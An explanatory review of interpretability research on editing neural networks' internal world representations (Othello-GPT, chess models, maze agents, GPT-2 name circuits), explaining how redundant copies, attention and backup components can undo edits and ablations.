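# Self-repair and redundant representations that undo edits to a network's world model

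## Editing a network's record of the world, and measuring what changes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It has found that a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can contain a record of the network's surroundings. The network in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), for instance, learned only to produce legal moves in the board game Othello, yet its activations track which disc lies on which square. Researchers can change such a record while the network runs, which lets them test what a trained agent is pursuing. They alter the agent's record of where something is, leave the thing itself in place, and see whether the agent's behavior follows the record. But the change may not affect behavior if the network also holds the same fact elsewhere, or if later parts of the network make up for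 the change, which is known as self-repair.

### The running example

An agent trained with a reward for reaching keys stands at a fork in a maze, with a key down the left corridor. Researchers find activations that show one pattern when the key is on the left and another when it is on the right. They overwrite the "left" pattern with the "right" one, but the agent still walks left.

The key's location may have no effect on which way the agent turns. Keys may have been on the left in nearly every training maze, so that the agent simply learned to head left. The experiment would then have revealed something important about the agent's goal, because such an agent will go wrong once keys appear elsewhere. Alternatively, the edit may not have held. The agent may be going after the key, and a record of the original location that survived somewhere in the network may have led it left. Both explanations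 predict that the agent goes left. Researchers can therefore learn little about the goal from a null result, meaning an edit after which they detect no change in behavior, until another measurement shows that the edit held.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to reach a piece of cheese. It sometimes ignored the cheese and walked to the top-right corner, the region where the cheese had always been during training. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 partly redirected the agent, but moving the actual cheese redirected it more strongly, which suggests that the edit left other cheese-tracking parts of the network unchanged.

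The world state is the set of facts about the environment that a network represents internally, such as the location of a key. An edit changes activations during a run so that the network represents a different world state. A copy is any place from which a researcher could recover the same world state, whether a layer, a channel, a time step or the input itself.

### How a transformer builds its output

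Much of the evidence on failed edits comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, or moves in a game) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) wrote each maze as a sequence of tokens listing the connected cells, then the start and the target. They trained transformers to continue the sequence with the path, cell by cell.

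At every token position the network keeps a running sum of activations, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer then adds two terms to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, slightly adapted, the stream z at position t after layer l is

z(t, l) = z(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream at the final position into logits. Layers only ever add. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out, whatever one layer has written stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, for example by adding its negative.

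The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as reading the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, weighting some more than others, and adding the result to the current stream. An edit can therefore come too late. Suppose the maze description names the key's cell at position 12. By layer 3, heads at later positions may already have copied that cell into the streams there, and an edit to position 12 at layer 4 would not change those copies.

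Attention also lets a network re-read its input. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied how a 64-layer coding model keeps track of which sub-task it is working on. Passing information to a later token uses up a layer, so the model cannot carry a state forward through hundreds of tokens. They propose that it frequently re-reads the task description and compares it with the code written so far. As evidence, they showed they could switch the model to a different sub-task halfway through by controlling what a set of attention heads read from the description. If the proposal is right, the prompt serves as a copy of the task information that an edit to a later internal state does not change.

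### Reading a state with a probe, and writing one

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a world state from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the residual stream x by a learned matrix W and picks the answer with the highest score. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a linear probe for each of the Othello network's eight layers, using activations from 3.5 million games. Accuracy was about 75% at best when the probes labelled each square black, white or empty, but reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. The network had represented the board in a form that the first set of labels did not fit, so a probe's failure is poor evidence that a state is absent.

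The matrix W also supplies a way to write. Each answer has its own direction in the space of activations, and the further the stream lies along that direction, the higher the probe scores that answer. Adding a multiple of the direction shifts what the probe reads:

x′ = x + α · p

Here p is the direction for the desired answer and α sets the size of the push. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, Nanda and colleagues pushed the stream along the "mine" direction for that square. They then compared the network's top N moves with the legal moves on the edited board, where N is the number of those legal moves, and counted the mismatches. Adding the direction at every layer cut the average from 2.723 errors to 0.10, so the network's top moves were nearly all legal on a board that the game had never reached. In the maze, the corresponding edit would push the stream along the direction for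 "key on the right".

A direction that lets a probe read information from a network may not work for editing that information. Spies and colleagues found that one of their maze networks stored each connection between cells in two features, one specific to the connection and one shared by all the separator tokens in the maze description. A single probe direction disturbs both features. They think this is why earlier attempts to edit similar networks with probe directions failed.

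A probe can also be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists three. The probe may pick up a property that only correlates with the target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information the probe has found. And a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise in activations that contain no information about the target.

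### Removing a signal and replacing it

An edit puts a different world state in place of the original. Many experiments do something cruder and take a component's contribution away, which is called ablation. The result depends on what goes in its place. The three usual choices, for a component whose normal output on input u is Z(u), are these:

- zero ablation sets the output to 0;
- mean ablation sets it to the average of Z(u) over many inputs;
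- resample ablation sets it to Z(u′), the output on some other input u′.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls an arbitrary value to the model. McGrath and colleagues note that zero usually lies outside the range of activations that occurred in training, so a change in behavior after zero ablation may reflect a malfunction more than a missing fact. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to that range but remove less information. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If every maze in the comparison set has its key on the left, neither method removes the information that the key is on the left.

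If the key is on the left in half the mazes and on the right in the other half, the mean activation might resemble the one for a key in the middle, or it might match no state the network ever represents. A resampled activation will encode "left" half the time, so a single draw shows very little. McGrath and colleagues average the effects of many draws, which is different from inserting the average activation once.

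In activation patching, researchers choose a second input instead of drawing one at random. They record activations from a run on that input, here the same maze with the key on the right, and insert them into the first run. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists this kind of counterfactual substitution separately from resampling, which draws the other input independently. Patching gives researchers studying goals a definite prediction that an agent that pursues the key should walk right after a successful replacement. Ablation only removes a piece of information, so the same agent might hesitate, wander or fall back on habit.

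Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, to find features that each represented a single connection in a maze. Adding a connection by setting its feature to a high value made the network plan routes through a passage that did not exist. This worked more often than removing a real connection by setting its feature to zero. Part of the difference is an artifact, because one of the two networks failed every removal test on mazes that had more connections than it could handle even without edits. The comparison therefore depends mainly on the other network, but it still gives some reason to be cautious when interpreting a failed removal.

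In the coding model, Sen Sharma and colleagues identified 122 attention heads that carry information about the next sub-task. The model could still do the task when they left those heads intact and blocked about 93% of the heads in the upper layers from attending to its description. But performance also changed little when they blocked only the 122 heads. It dropped sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250. Anyone who had run only the 122-head test could have concluded that the signal in those heads was irrelevant to what the model did next.

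### Direct, indirect and total effect

Interpreting results like this requires separating what a component does by itself from how the rest of the network responds. McGrath and colleagues do this with three quantities from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in output when the rest of the network can respond. The direct effect is the change in output when every other component keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the component keeps its original value but downstream components take the values they would have had after the change.

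As an example with invented numbers, suppose an early head in the maze agent carries the key's location, and we measure the output as the agent's score for "left" minus its score for "right". A later head contributes nothing in the normal run but adds 3 to this difference when the early head is silenced.

| Run | Early head | Later head | Everything else | Lead for "left" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
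| Normal | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | |
| Early head removed, later head held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −4 (direct) |
| Early head kept, later head at its post-removal value | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 | +3 (indirect) |
| Early head removed, later head free to respond | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 (total) |

The direct effect of −4 would have been enough by itself to turn the agent right, but the total effect is −1, so the agent still goes left. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total here because the contributions add up. They may not in a network where components interact, so the indirect effect is defined separately, not as the total minus the direct effect.

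Ablating a component and observing the output measures the total effect. The direct effect is often easy to compute too. The residual stream is a sum, so once the researcher fixes the network's final normalization factor, each component's share of a logit is its output multiplied by the unembedding matrix. But only components at the final token position have a direct effect, because anything written at an earlier position must pass through at least one attention head to reach the output. An edit at the position where the maze description names the key therefore has no direct effect and can change the output only through later layers.

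McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model, even though removing a component also deprives later ones of their input. This is partly because of what they named the hydra effect, in which a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is removed.

### What counts as a world model

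All of this takes for granted that the network has a record to edit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", turn that assumption into a set of conditions. Call the world W; in the example, this is the maze. An observation function α turns it into the input X, say a picture, and the network computes a function f from X to its outputs Y. Cut the network at some intermediate stage Z, so that f factors into two steps:

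f = f₂ ∘ f₁, with f₁ from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y

Z contains a world model M, such as the key's location, if a function g that computes M from Z gives the same answer as a function φ₁ that computes M from the maze itself: g ∘ f₁ ∘ α = φ₁. A good approximation is enough. Both g and φ₁ must belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions, in which case g is a linear probe. Without this restriction, a complicated g could compute M itself, and any Z that kept the necessary information would qualify.

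Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can extract M directly from the input, and "emergent" if none can extract it from the output. The maze agent may well fail the first condition, because a linear function might be able to locate a brightly colored key in the raw picture. Any state that fails this condition also has a ready-made copy in the input.

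Nothing so far requires the second half of the network, f₂, to use M in computing the output. Li and colleagues call a world model causal if M predicts some aspect of the output. Formally, some function φ₂ satisfies h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where h picks out that aspect (left or right). They illustrate this with a single neuron in a network that OpenAI researchers trained on product reviews in 2017. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones. Editing a record is informative only if the network uses it, so from here on "world model" means a causal one.

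A state can meet the reading condition and fail the causal one. Li and colleagues imagine a Z with two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, where Z₁ contains the world model and f₂ uses only Z₂. In the maze, suppose both parts store the key's location, with −1 for "left" and +1 for "right", and the agent's turn depends only on Z₂. A probe on Z₁ is then always correct, and its output predicts every turn, because the two parts agree in normal runs. They differ only when a researcher sets Z₁ to +1 and leaves Z₂ at −1. The probe's output then puts the key on the right, but the agent, which pursues the key, walks left. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking the causal condition on values of Z that no ordinary input produces.

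Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that the information a probe can read from a network's tokens can differ from the information the network uses. They studied a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the tokens covering the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly readable from the same tokens, yet swapping them changed the answer from 1 to 2. They tentatively suggest that by the final layers the count has already moved to the token that produces the answer, so the network no longer uses the shape tokens. They tested only one small network on 20 image pairs, but work on language has had similar results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)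 cites experiments from 2021, known as amnesic probing, in which researchers removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the task. The probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a parallel in human vision, where the category of a seen object can be read from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorize it.

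For a transformer, the natural choice of Z is the set of activations at every token position in a given layer. An edit at one position changes only a small part of Z, and any other position may still encode the key's original location.

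## Unedited copies that restore the original state

Othello-GPT, the network in *Emergent World Representations* that learned to continue Othello games, is the clearest case of an edit being undone. Researchers changed the color of a disc in the network's representation of the board at one layer, and the original color had returned by the next layer. Because Othello has exact rules, they could also compare the network's moves with those allowed on the edited board.

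### How Othello-GPT stores the board

A move in Othello is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's color. Flipping a single disc can therefore make some moves legal and others illegal.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers and received neither the board nor the rules, only a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 tiles on which a player can place a disc. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and in new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorization, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on unseen test games was still only 0.02%.

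A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, predicted the state of each tile from the activations. It misclassified 11.3% of tiles at layer 1, 1.7% at layer 7, its best layer, and 4.6% at layer 8. A researcher can therefore recover the board from any layer, though less reliably from the first.

The same holds for every position in the move list, because the network predicts a next move after each one. After 20 moves it has computed 8 × 20 = 160 activation vectors. The vectors at each position describe the board after that move, so those at position 20 describe the current board. Most discs keep their color from one move to the next, so much of the current board can be recovered from the vectors at position 19 alone.

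### Flipping one disc

Suppose the researchers want the disc on C4 to count as black instead of white. They hold the probe fixed and adjust the activation x at the last position until the probe reads the new board, B′:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. Training a probe uses the same calculation but changes the probe instead of the activation.

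An edit at one layer changes one of the 160 vectors. The attention heads in the next layer read from all 20 positions, and 19 of those still describe the real game. An edit at position 20 cannot change the other 19, because heads read only from the current position and earlier ones. *Emergent World Representations* therefore predicts that editing a single layer will do little. Instead, it edits the last position at a chosen starting layer, lets the network compute the next layer, edits again, and repeats this through the final layer.

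In one example game, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and the probe read the new color. After layer 6, the probe read the original color again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped reversing it.

The paper illustrates this case and includes 100 such cases in the supplementary material, but it does not report how often a flipped disc reverts. The illustration also does not show why the reversals stopped. Repeating the edit may have stopped them, or the later layers may do less to restore the board even without repeated edits. Making the first edit at layer 7 would help distinguish between these explanations.

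There is some evidence that depth matters. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a network of the same design and sorted its attention heads by where they read from. About 87% of the heads in layers 5 and 6 read from the moves of one player or the other, compared with only about a quarter in layers 7 and 8. If Othello-GPT is similar, most of the attention that could copy the original board back to the last position happens before layer 7.

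### How well repeated edits work

*Emergent World Representations* tested the edits on 2,000 cases, each consisting of a partial game, a tile and a new state for that tile. Half of the edited boards could arise in legal play, and the rest were impossible to reach, so the network never saw them in training. The paper counted mismatches between the network's predicted moves and the legal moves on the edited board, as Nanda and colleagues later did.

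| Edited boards | No edit | Edits from layer 4 to the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in legal play | 2.68 errors | 0.12 errors |
| Unreachable in legal play | 2.59 errors | 0.06 errors |

The "no edit" column shows the errors a network would make if it ignored the edit entirely. Editing five layers removed about 96% of those errors on reachable boards and 98% on unreachable ones.

Li and colleagues, who returned to the experiment in 2025, describe editing only one layer as having a positive effect, but a smaller one than editing across layers. The one-layer edit moved the network's predictions part of the way, which a researcher who checked only the top predicted move could easily miss.

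Nanda and colleagues also found that their linear edits changed the network's predictions only if they edited enough layers. The edits reached 0.10 errors when applied at every layer.

They also erased discs, by pushing the stream toward "empty" for a tile on which someone had already played. This is a hard test, because the move that filled the tile is still in the input. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer write "someone has played here" into later positions. A probe for empty tiles was right 76.8% of the time before those heads had acted and 98.9% afterward. Even so, erasing a disc at every layer cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. An edit can still work when the input holds an intact copy, provided the researcher keeps overwriting whatever the network derives from it.

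The network also stores the board less directly, as a record of which discs the latest move flipped. Together with the previous board, this record is enough to work out the current one. Nanda and colleagues could read the record and tried editing it instead. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. A researcher who searched only for activations that encode each disc's current color would miss this record.

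### Where the original board comes back from

Li and colleagues argue that these one-layer edits are weak because they change only the last position in a layer. Every route from input to output must cross the layer's full set of positions, but it can bypass the last one. Information can stay at an earlier position for a layer or two and then reach the last position through an attention head, which allows the original board state to return after the edit.

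Editing the last position at many layers does not fully cut off the original state either. Li and colleagues describe this method as an ensemble of partial edits. Each edit overwrites the original information that has returned since the previous one.

After the final layer, the network computes its prediction from the last position alone, so unedited copies at other positions cannot interfere with an edit there. But no layers remain to work out which moves the edited board allows. In general, later edits face less interference from other positions but leave fewer layers to use the edited board.

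Li and colleagues think it is possible to devise an edit that covers every position at a single layer. This would be harder to specify than an edit to the last position, because each earlier position describes the board at an earlier point in the game. Flipping C4 consistently therefore means deciding when it changed color and what followed from that. If no legal game can reach the edited board, no consistent history exists for the earlier positions to describe.

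Other explanations are possible. Nanda and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why they had to edit several layers. The network may still use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, even after the edit has changed what the probe reads. Or later layers may respond to the edit by contributing more, which is known as the hydra effect. They did not test either hypothesis.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained another network of the same design and built an activation vector that encoded the board from a different game. Baldwin then replaced the whole residual stream at one position with this vector, leaving nothing of the original there. Across roughly 28,000 replacements, the network's moves fitted the new board best when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. When it came too early, the board mostly reverted to the one from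 the real game.

The overwritten stream kept nothing of the original board, so the reversion must have come from attention rebuilding the board with information from earlier positions, as Li and colleagues' account predicts. Baldwin does not report how often or how completely the board reverted, and the experiment does not show that information left over in the stream is harmless in smaller edits.

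Baldwin also edited the record of whose turn it was, switching it from white to black after layer 1. Later layers rebuilt the board with the colors largely reversed, even when the switch came as late as layer 3. The network is therefore still working out the board from the list of moves in the early layers. A direct edit to the board at that stage conflicts with this calculation, while an edit to one of the calculation's inputs carries through to the board.

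Self-repair requires later components to behave differently because of the edit, so the return of the original state is not enough to show it. Suppose layer 6 always adds some evidence that C4 is white. If the edit at layer 5 was only just large enough to flip the probe's reading, that contribution could flip it back without layer 6 behaving any differently than in a normal run. To establish self-repair, researchers would have to compare what layer 6 writes with and without the edit, and none of these experiments reports that comparison.

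### A preference that reverted

Another experiment by Baldwin comes closer to testing an agent's goals. Baldwin generated games in which each player favored one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. A network trained on these games learned to predict moves that fit the player's preference, and a probe could identify the favored corner with up to 99% accuracy.

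When the preference was edited at one layer, the network went back to its original predictions, so Baldwin applied the edit at several layers. At best this made the move nearest the new corner the top prediction. The move nearest the old corner still ranked above the other legal moves, and no setting fully reversed the preference. Stronger edits made the network give legal and illegal moves similar probabilities.

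The board probably served as a copy of the player's preference. A player who favors the top left leaves discs there, so the discs' positions reveal the preference. Baldwin confirmed this by probing the network trained on unbiased games. That network had no reason to track preferences, but the probe still identified the favored corner with up to 93% accuracy. The edit also disturbed the network's record of the board, which the following layers then restored. Baldwin suggests this may be why early edits had no apparent effect.

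The edits at several layers give some reason to think that the preference played a part in the predictions, but they also disturbed the board, so they do not isolate its role. Someone who tried only the one-layer edit might have concluded that the preference played no part.

### When one layer is enough

Some one-layer edits do work. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports flipping discs by reversing the residual stream's component along a single direction after layer 4. Where this failed, editing after layer 3 instead gave good results. Baldwin flipped two discs with one edit at layer 4 and obtained nearly the right probabilities for every move.

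Both had to tune the strength of the edit. Nanda multiplied the reversed component by values from 0 to 16, and describes the results as case studies from a project of about 20 hours. The edits also took only partial effect. On an unedited board, each legal move typically had a log probability of about −2, or 14%, and illegal moves were near −11, or about 1 in 60,000. Nanda regards lifting a newly legal move from −11 to −4 as a major effect, but −4 is only about 2%. Such a move would still rank far above the illegal ones, so a partial edit could pass as a complete success if it were measured by counting errors among the top moves.

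Nanda also points out that Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training. This favors storing information more than once, since any one copy may be switched off. Some of the redundancy in these experiments may therefore come from how this particular network was trained.

Strong edits also affect tiles they weren't meant to change. In one of Baldwin's examples, pushing A1 from white to black also turned B2 black, because the directions for the two tiles overlap. The network then gave a low probability to a move that should have stayed legal but was illegal with B2 black.

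Hazineh and colleagues mapped where one-layer edits take effect. In each of 50 games, they chose a point with two possible next moves, ran the network on one of them, and edited the activations at one layer to encode the board that the other move would have produced. They measured how closely the network's scores matched those from a run where the other move was played. The edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, even though the probe there was about 99.5% accurate.

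The failure in the last two layers is different from the reversal at C4. The network has probably already used the board to choose its moves by those layers, so an edit there comes too late to change them. In both cases the network plays by the original board, but after a reversal, a probe at a later layer reads the original board again, whereas an edit made too late can stay readable to the end.

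Hazineh and colleagues found that a probe could read the board from a one-layer network, but editing that representation did not change the network's moves. They concluded that the network did not use it. The timing of the edit may also explain part of this result, because an edit to the only layer's output can affect the moves only through the final matrix. The edit might therefore have failed even if the network did use the representation.

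Researchers who edited a single layer found that the edit failed late in the game. They suggested that Othello-GPT may fall back on surface statistics when few moves remain. Nanda and colleagues did find that, in this phase, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the full board. Yet when they edited positions after move 30 at every layer, the errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, so the board representation still affected the network's moves. The two studies used different networks, edits and measures, so they don't cleanly compare editing one layer with editing many. Still, the later result makes the failure of a one-layer edit weak evidence that a network has stopped using its world model.

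### Outvoting the remaining copies

A toy model shows why partial edits can leave behavior unchanged. Suppose the maze agent from the running example holds five copies of the key's location. A copy counts as +1 if it puts the key on the left and −1 if it puts the key on the right. The agent averages the five values and goes left when the result is positive. A researcher flips the copies one at a time.

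| Copies flipped | Average | Agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | left |
| 1 | 0.6 | left |
| 2 | 0.2 | left |
| 3 | −0.2 | right |
| 4 | −0.6 | right |
| 5 | −1.0 | right |

Each edit moves the average by 0.4, but the agent's choice changes only with the third edit. The outcome after one or two edits is an override, meaning that the original state still determines behavior even though the edit took effect where the researcher made it. A researcher who recorded only the agent's turns would see no effect from the first two edits and might stop there, while recording the average would show an effect from the first edit.

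Equal weights are a convenient assumption. In general, the agent turns if the combined weight of the edited copies exceeds one half. If one copy had a weight of 0.6 and the other four had 0.1 each, flipping only the heavy one would lower the average to −0.2 and turn the agent. Flipping all four light ones would leave the average at 0.2, and the agent would still go left.

The model may also explain why tuning can make a one-layer edit work. If the researcher sets one of five equal copies to −a instead of −1 while the other four stay at 1, the average is (4 − a)/5, which turns negative once a exceeds 4. The larger multipliers in Nanda's experiments may have worked this way. When such an edit succeeds, it shows that the network uses the state, but not that the edit reached every copy.

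So far the copies do not affect one another, and in a real network they do. Suppose instead that each layer moves an edited copy a fraction r of the way back toward +1, because attention keeps bringing in the original state from other positions. If the copy starts at −1, then after k more layers its value is

x(k) = 1 − 2(1 − r)^k

With r = 0.3, the edited copy goes from −1 to −0.4, then 0.02, then about 0.31, so after two layers it is back on the original side of zero. An edit one layer before the network reads the copy would hold, but the same edit three layers before would not, which resembles Baldwin's finding that early replacements revert. Editing again at every layer keeps the copy negative. The numbers are invented and r surely varies between layers, but a constant pull toward the original state is enough to reverse an edit without any component reacting to it.

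### Edits to chess-playing transformers

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended these experiments to chess. The networks learned only to predict the next character in records of real games, yet linear probes could recover the board from their activations. *Emergent World Representations* had used random games, so the chess experiments tested whether networks also form editable representations of the board when they are trained on games whose players were trying to win.

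*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post that preceded the paper, describes the edit. The edit subtracts the direction for the piece that the network is about to move, such as "white pawn on c2", from the residual stream. Five moves are then sampled and checked for legality on a board without that piece. The edit targets a piece the network is about to move because deleting one at random would leave most of the network's moves legal whether or not the edit worked.

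Across 5,000 cases, the edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% in a network with 50 million parameters, and from 41.0% to 90.4% in one with 25 million. Without the edit, the share is well above zero because the network sometimes samples a move by another piece.

The edit did more than discourage the network from moving the pawn, because some of the network's moves depended on the pawn's square being empty. Of the larger network's moves after the edit, 92.0% were legal on the board without the pawn, but only 85.4% were legal on the original board. At least 6.6% of the moves must therefore have been legal only with the pawn gone, as when a rook passes through the square where it stood.

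The post does not break these results down by the number of layers edited, so the 8% of moves that remained illegal cannot be attributed to surviving copies. Much of the shortfall seems to come from the strength of the edit. When the edit was too weak, the network made the same illegal moves as before, and when it was too strong, the network output random characters. Tuning the strength for each move raised the rate of legal moves to about 98%. That is an upper bound, since the search picked whichever strength produced legal moves.

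*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compared two ways of editing the internal board representation of a 12-layer network trained on chess games. Edits that used linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, while edits that used the features of a sparse autoencoder succeeded 41% of the time. Success was measured by how much probability the network gave to legal moves. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

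Davis and colleagues also found that their probes read the board most accurately at later layers, but edits worked best at earlier ones, and deeper edits made the network worse at producing valid moves. Baldwin found the same mismatch in Othello, where probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 and whole-board replacements worked best at layers 4 and 5. A researcher who edits the layer with the best probe will therefore tend to edit too late, and a null result there may reflect the choice of layer more than anything about the agent.

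### Recovery from damaged inputs

All of these networks play board games, so it is unclear whether ordinary language models also spread information across positions in a way that could undo an edit. Garg and Beck provide indirect evidence in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026). They altered prompts instead of activations. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or inserted irrelevant sentences, without changing the correct answer. They then examined how models could still answer correctly.

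Their main method was activation patching. They inserted activations from the undamaged input at chosen positions and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed.

They first applied this to a small 10-layer transformer, with attention heads but no MLPs, that continued arithmetic sequences. At the first layer, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. Three or four layers later, the pattern had reversed, and patching the damaged positions did almost nothing. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift from damaged to undamaged positions, at depths that depended on the task.

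The undamaged positions carry the effect in the middle of the network because they have already received information from the damaged ones. In a maze prompt, an edit at the word that names the key's location could therefore be too late if it is made even a few layers in.

No single layer's attention heads seemed essential to the recovery. When Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer of the small model, accuracy stayed close to normal on average. The small model was trained only on undamaged sequences, so its tolerance did not come from training on damaged ones. The language models' training data may well have included misspelled and garbled text, which makes their tolerance less surprising.

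Damage to an input is only partly comparable to an edit. Garg and Beck chose damage that preserved the answer, and arithmetic sequences are highly redundant, since a few intact terms are enough to determine the rule. A list of Othello moves is much less redundant, because changing one move can change the whole board. Most of their damage also removed information without replacing it with a definite alternative. The damage closest to an edit replaced numbers in a sequence with other plausible numbers, which contradicted the intact terms around them.

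In another respect, it is harder to change the model's state with an edit than with damaged input. Damaged input leaves every layer with less evidence, and the small model's accuracy fell as the damage spread, reaching 50% when about 40% of the sequence was affected. An edit to an internal activation leaves the input intact, so any later layer that reads from other positions still has access to everything it needs to restore the original state.

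## Backup components that take over after a removal

Unedited copies of a representation can undo an edit even when every later layer behaves as it does in a normal run. In some networks, components also change their behavior in response to an edit. When researchers remove one component, others that had contributed little may take over its function. These backup components can make an important component look unnecessary. The best-studied ones help a small language model choose between two names.

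### Choosing between two names

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the margin between the two names, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

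Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others carry that information to the final position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then read the remaining name and write it into the residual stream at the final position. To check that the name-movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues fed them the representations of many different names. The name each head received was among the top five words in its output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

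To check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job, the researchers removed all three name-movers at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but removed any sign of which name was the answer. The margin fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then remeasured every head's direct effect with the name-movers removed, and found that heads that had previously added a little to the margin were now its main contributors. They selected eight of these heads and called them backup name-movers. The name-movers are the main source of the answer in the intact model, but someone who saw only the 5% drop could have concluded that they hardly matter.

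The boundary of this group is somewhat arbitrary, because Wang and colleagues chose the cutoff by hand and left out heads that already had another role in the circuit. Only four of the eight heads closely resemble name-movers in the intact model. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both, and the last two attend mostly to "John".

Some of the recovery came from two other heads that are not backups and that normally lower the score for "Mary". After the removal they lowered it less, and one began to raise it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions the backup interpretation more broadly. Seven heads in this task followed the paper's proposed law for how components respond to a removal, and all seven were counterweights, which already oppose the signal in the intact network.

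Even with the backups added, the circuit of 26 heads does not fully explain how the model behaves when some of those heads are missing. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the margins. The margins were close for most sets of heads, but they found by deliberate search some sets for which the margins differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

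### Measuring the response in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a larger model doing a different task. The model, a 32-layer member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters, completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the model's top answer relative to the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

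They used resample ablation to replace the entire output of one attention or MLP layer at the final position with that layer's output on another prompt, and averaged the effects over 15 such prompts.

To measure the response, they calculated how much each later layer contributed to the answer's logit before and after the removal. If they removed the attention output at layer k, the compensatory effect was

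CE(k) = Σ ΔD(a, l) for l > k, plus Σ ΔD(m, l) for l ≥ k

Here ΔD(a, l) is the change in the direct contribution of layer l's attention, and ΔD(m, l) is the change for its MLP. The MLP sum starts at layer k because in this model each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads. A positive total means the later components together now support the original answer more strongly, or oppose it less.

In one example, removing the attention output at layer 18 made the attention output at layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Several MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less, perhaps because their function is to erase signals that earlier layers have written.

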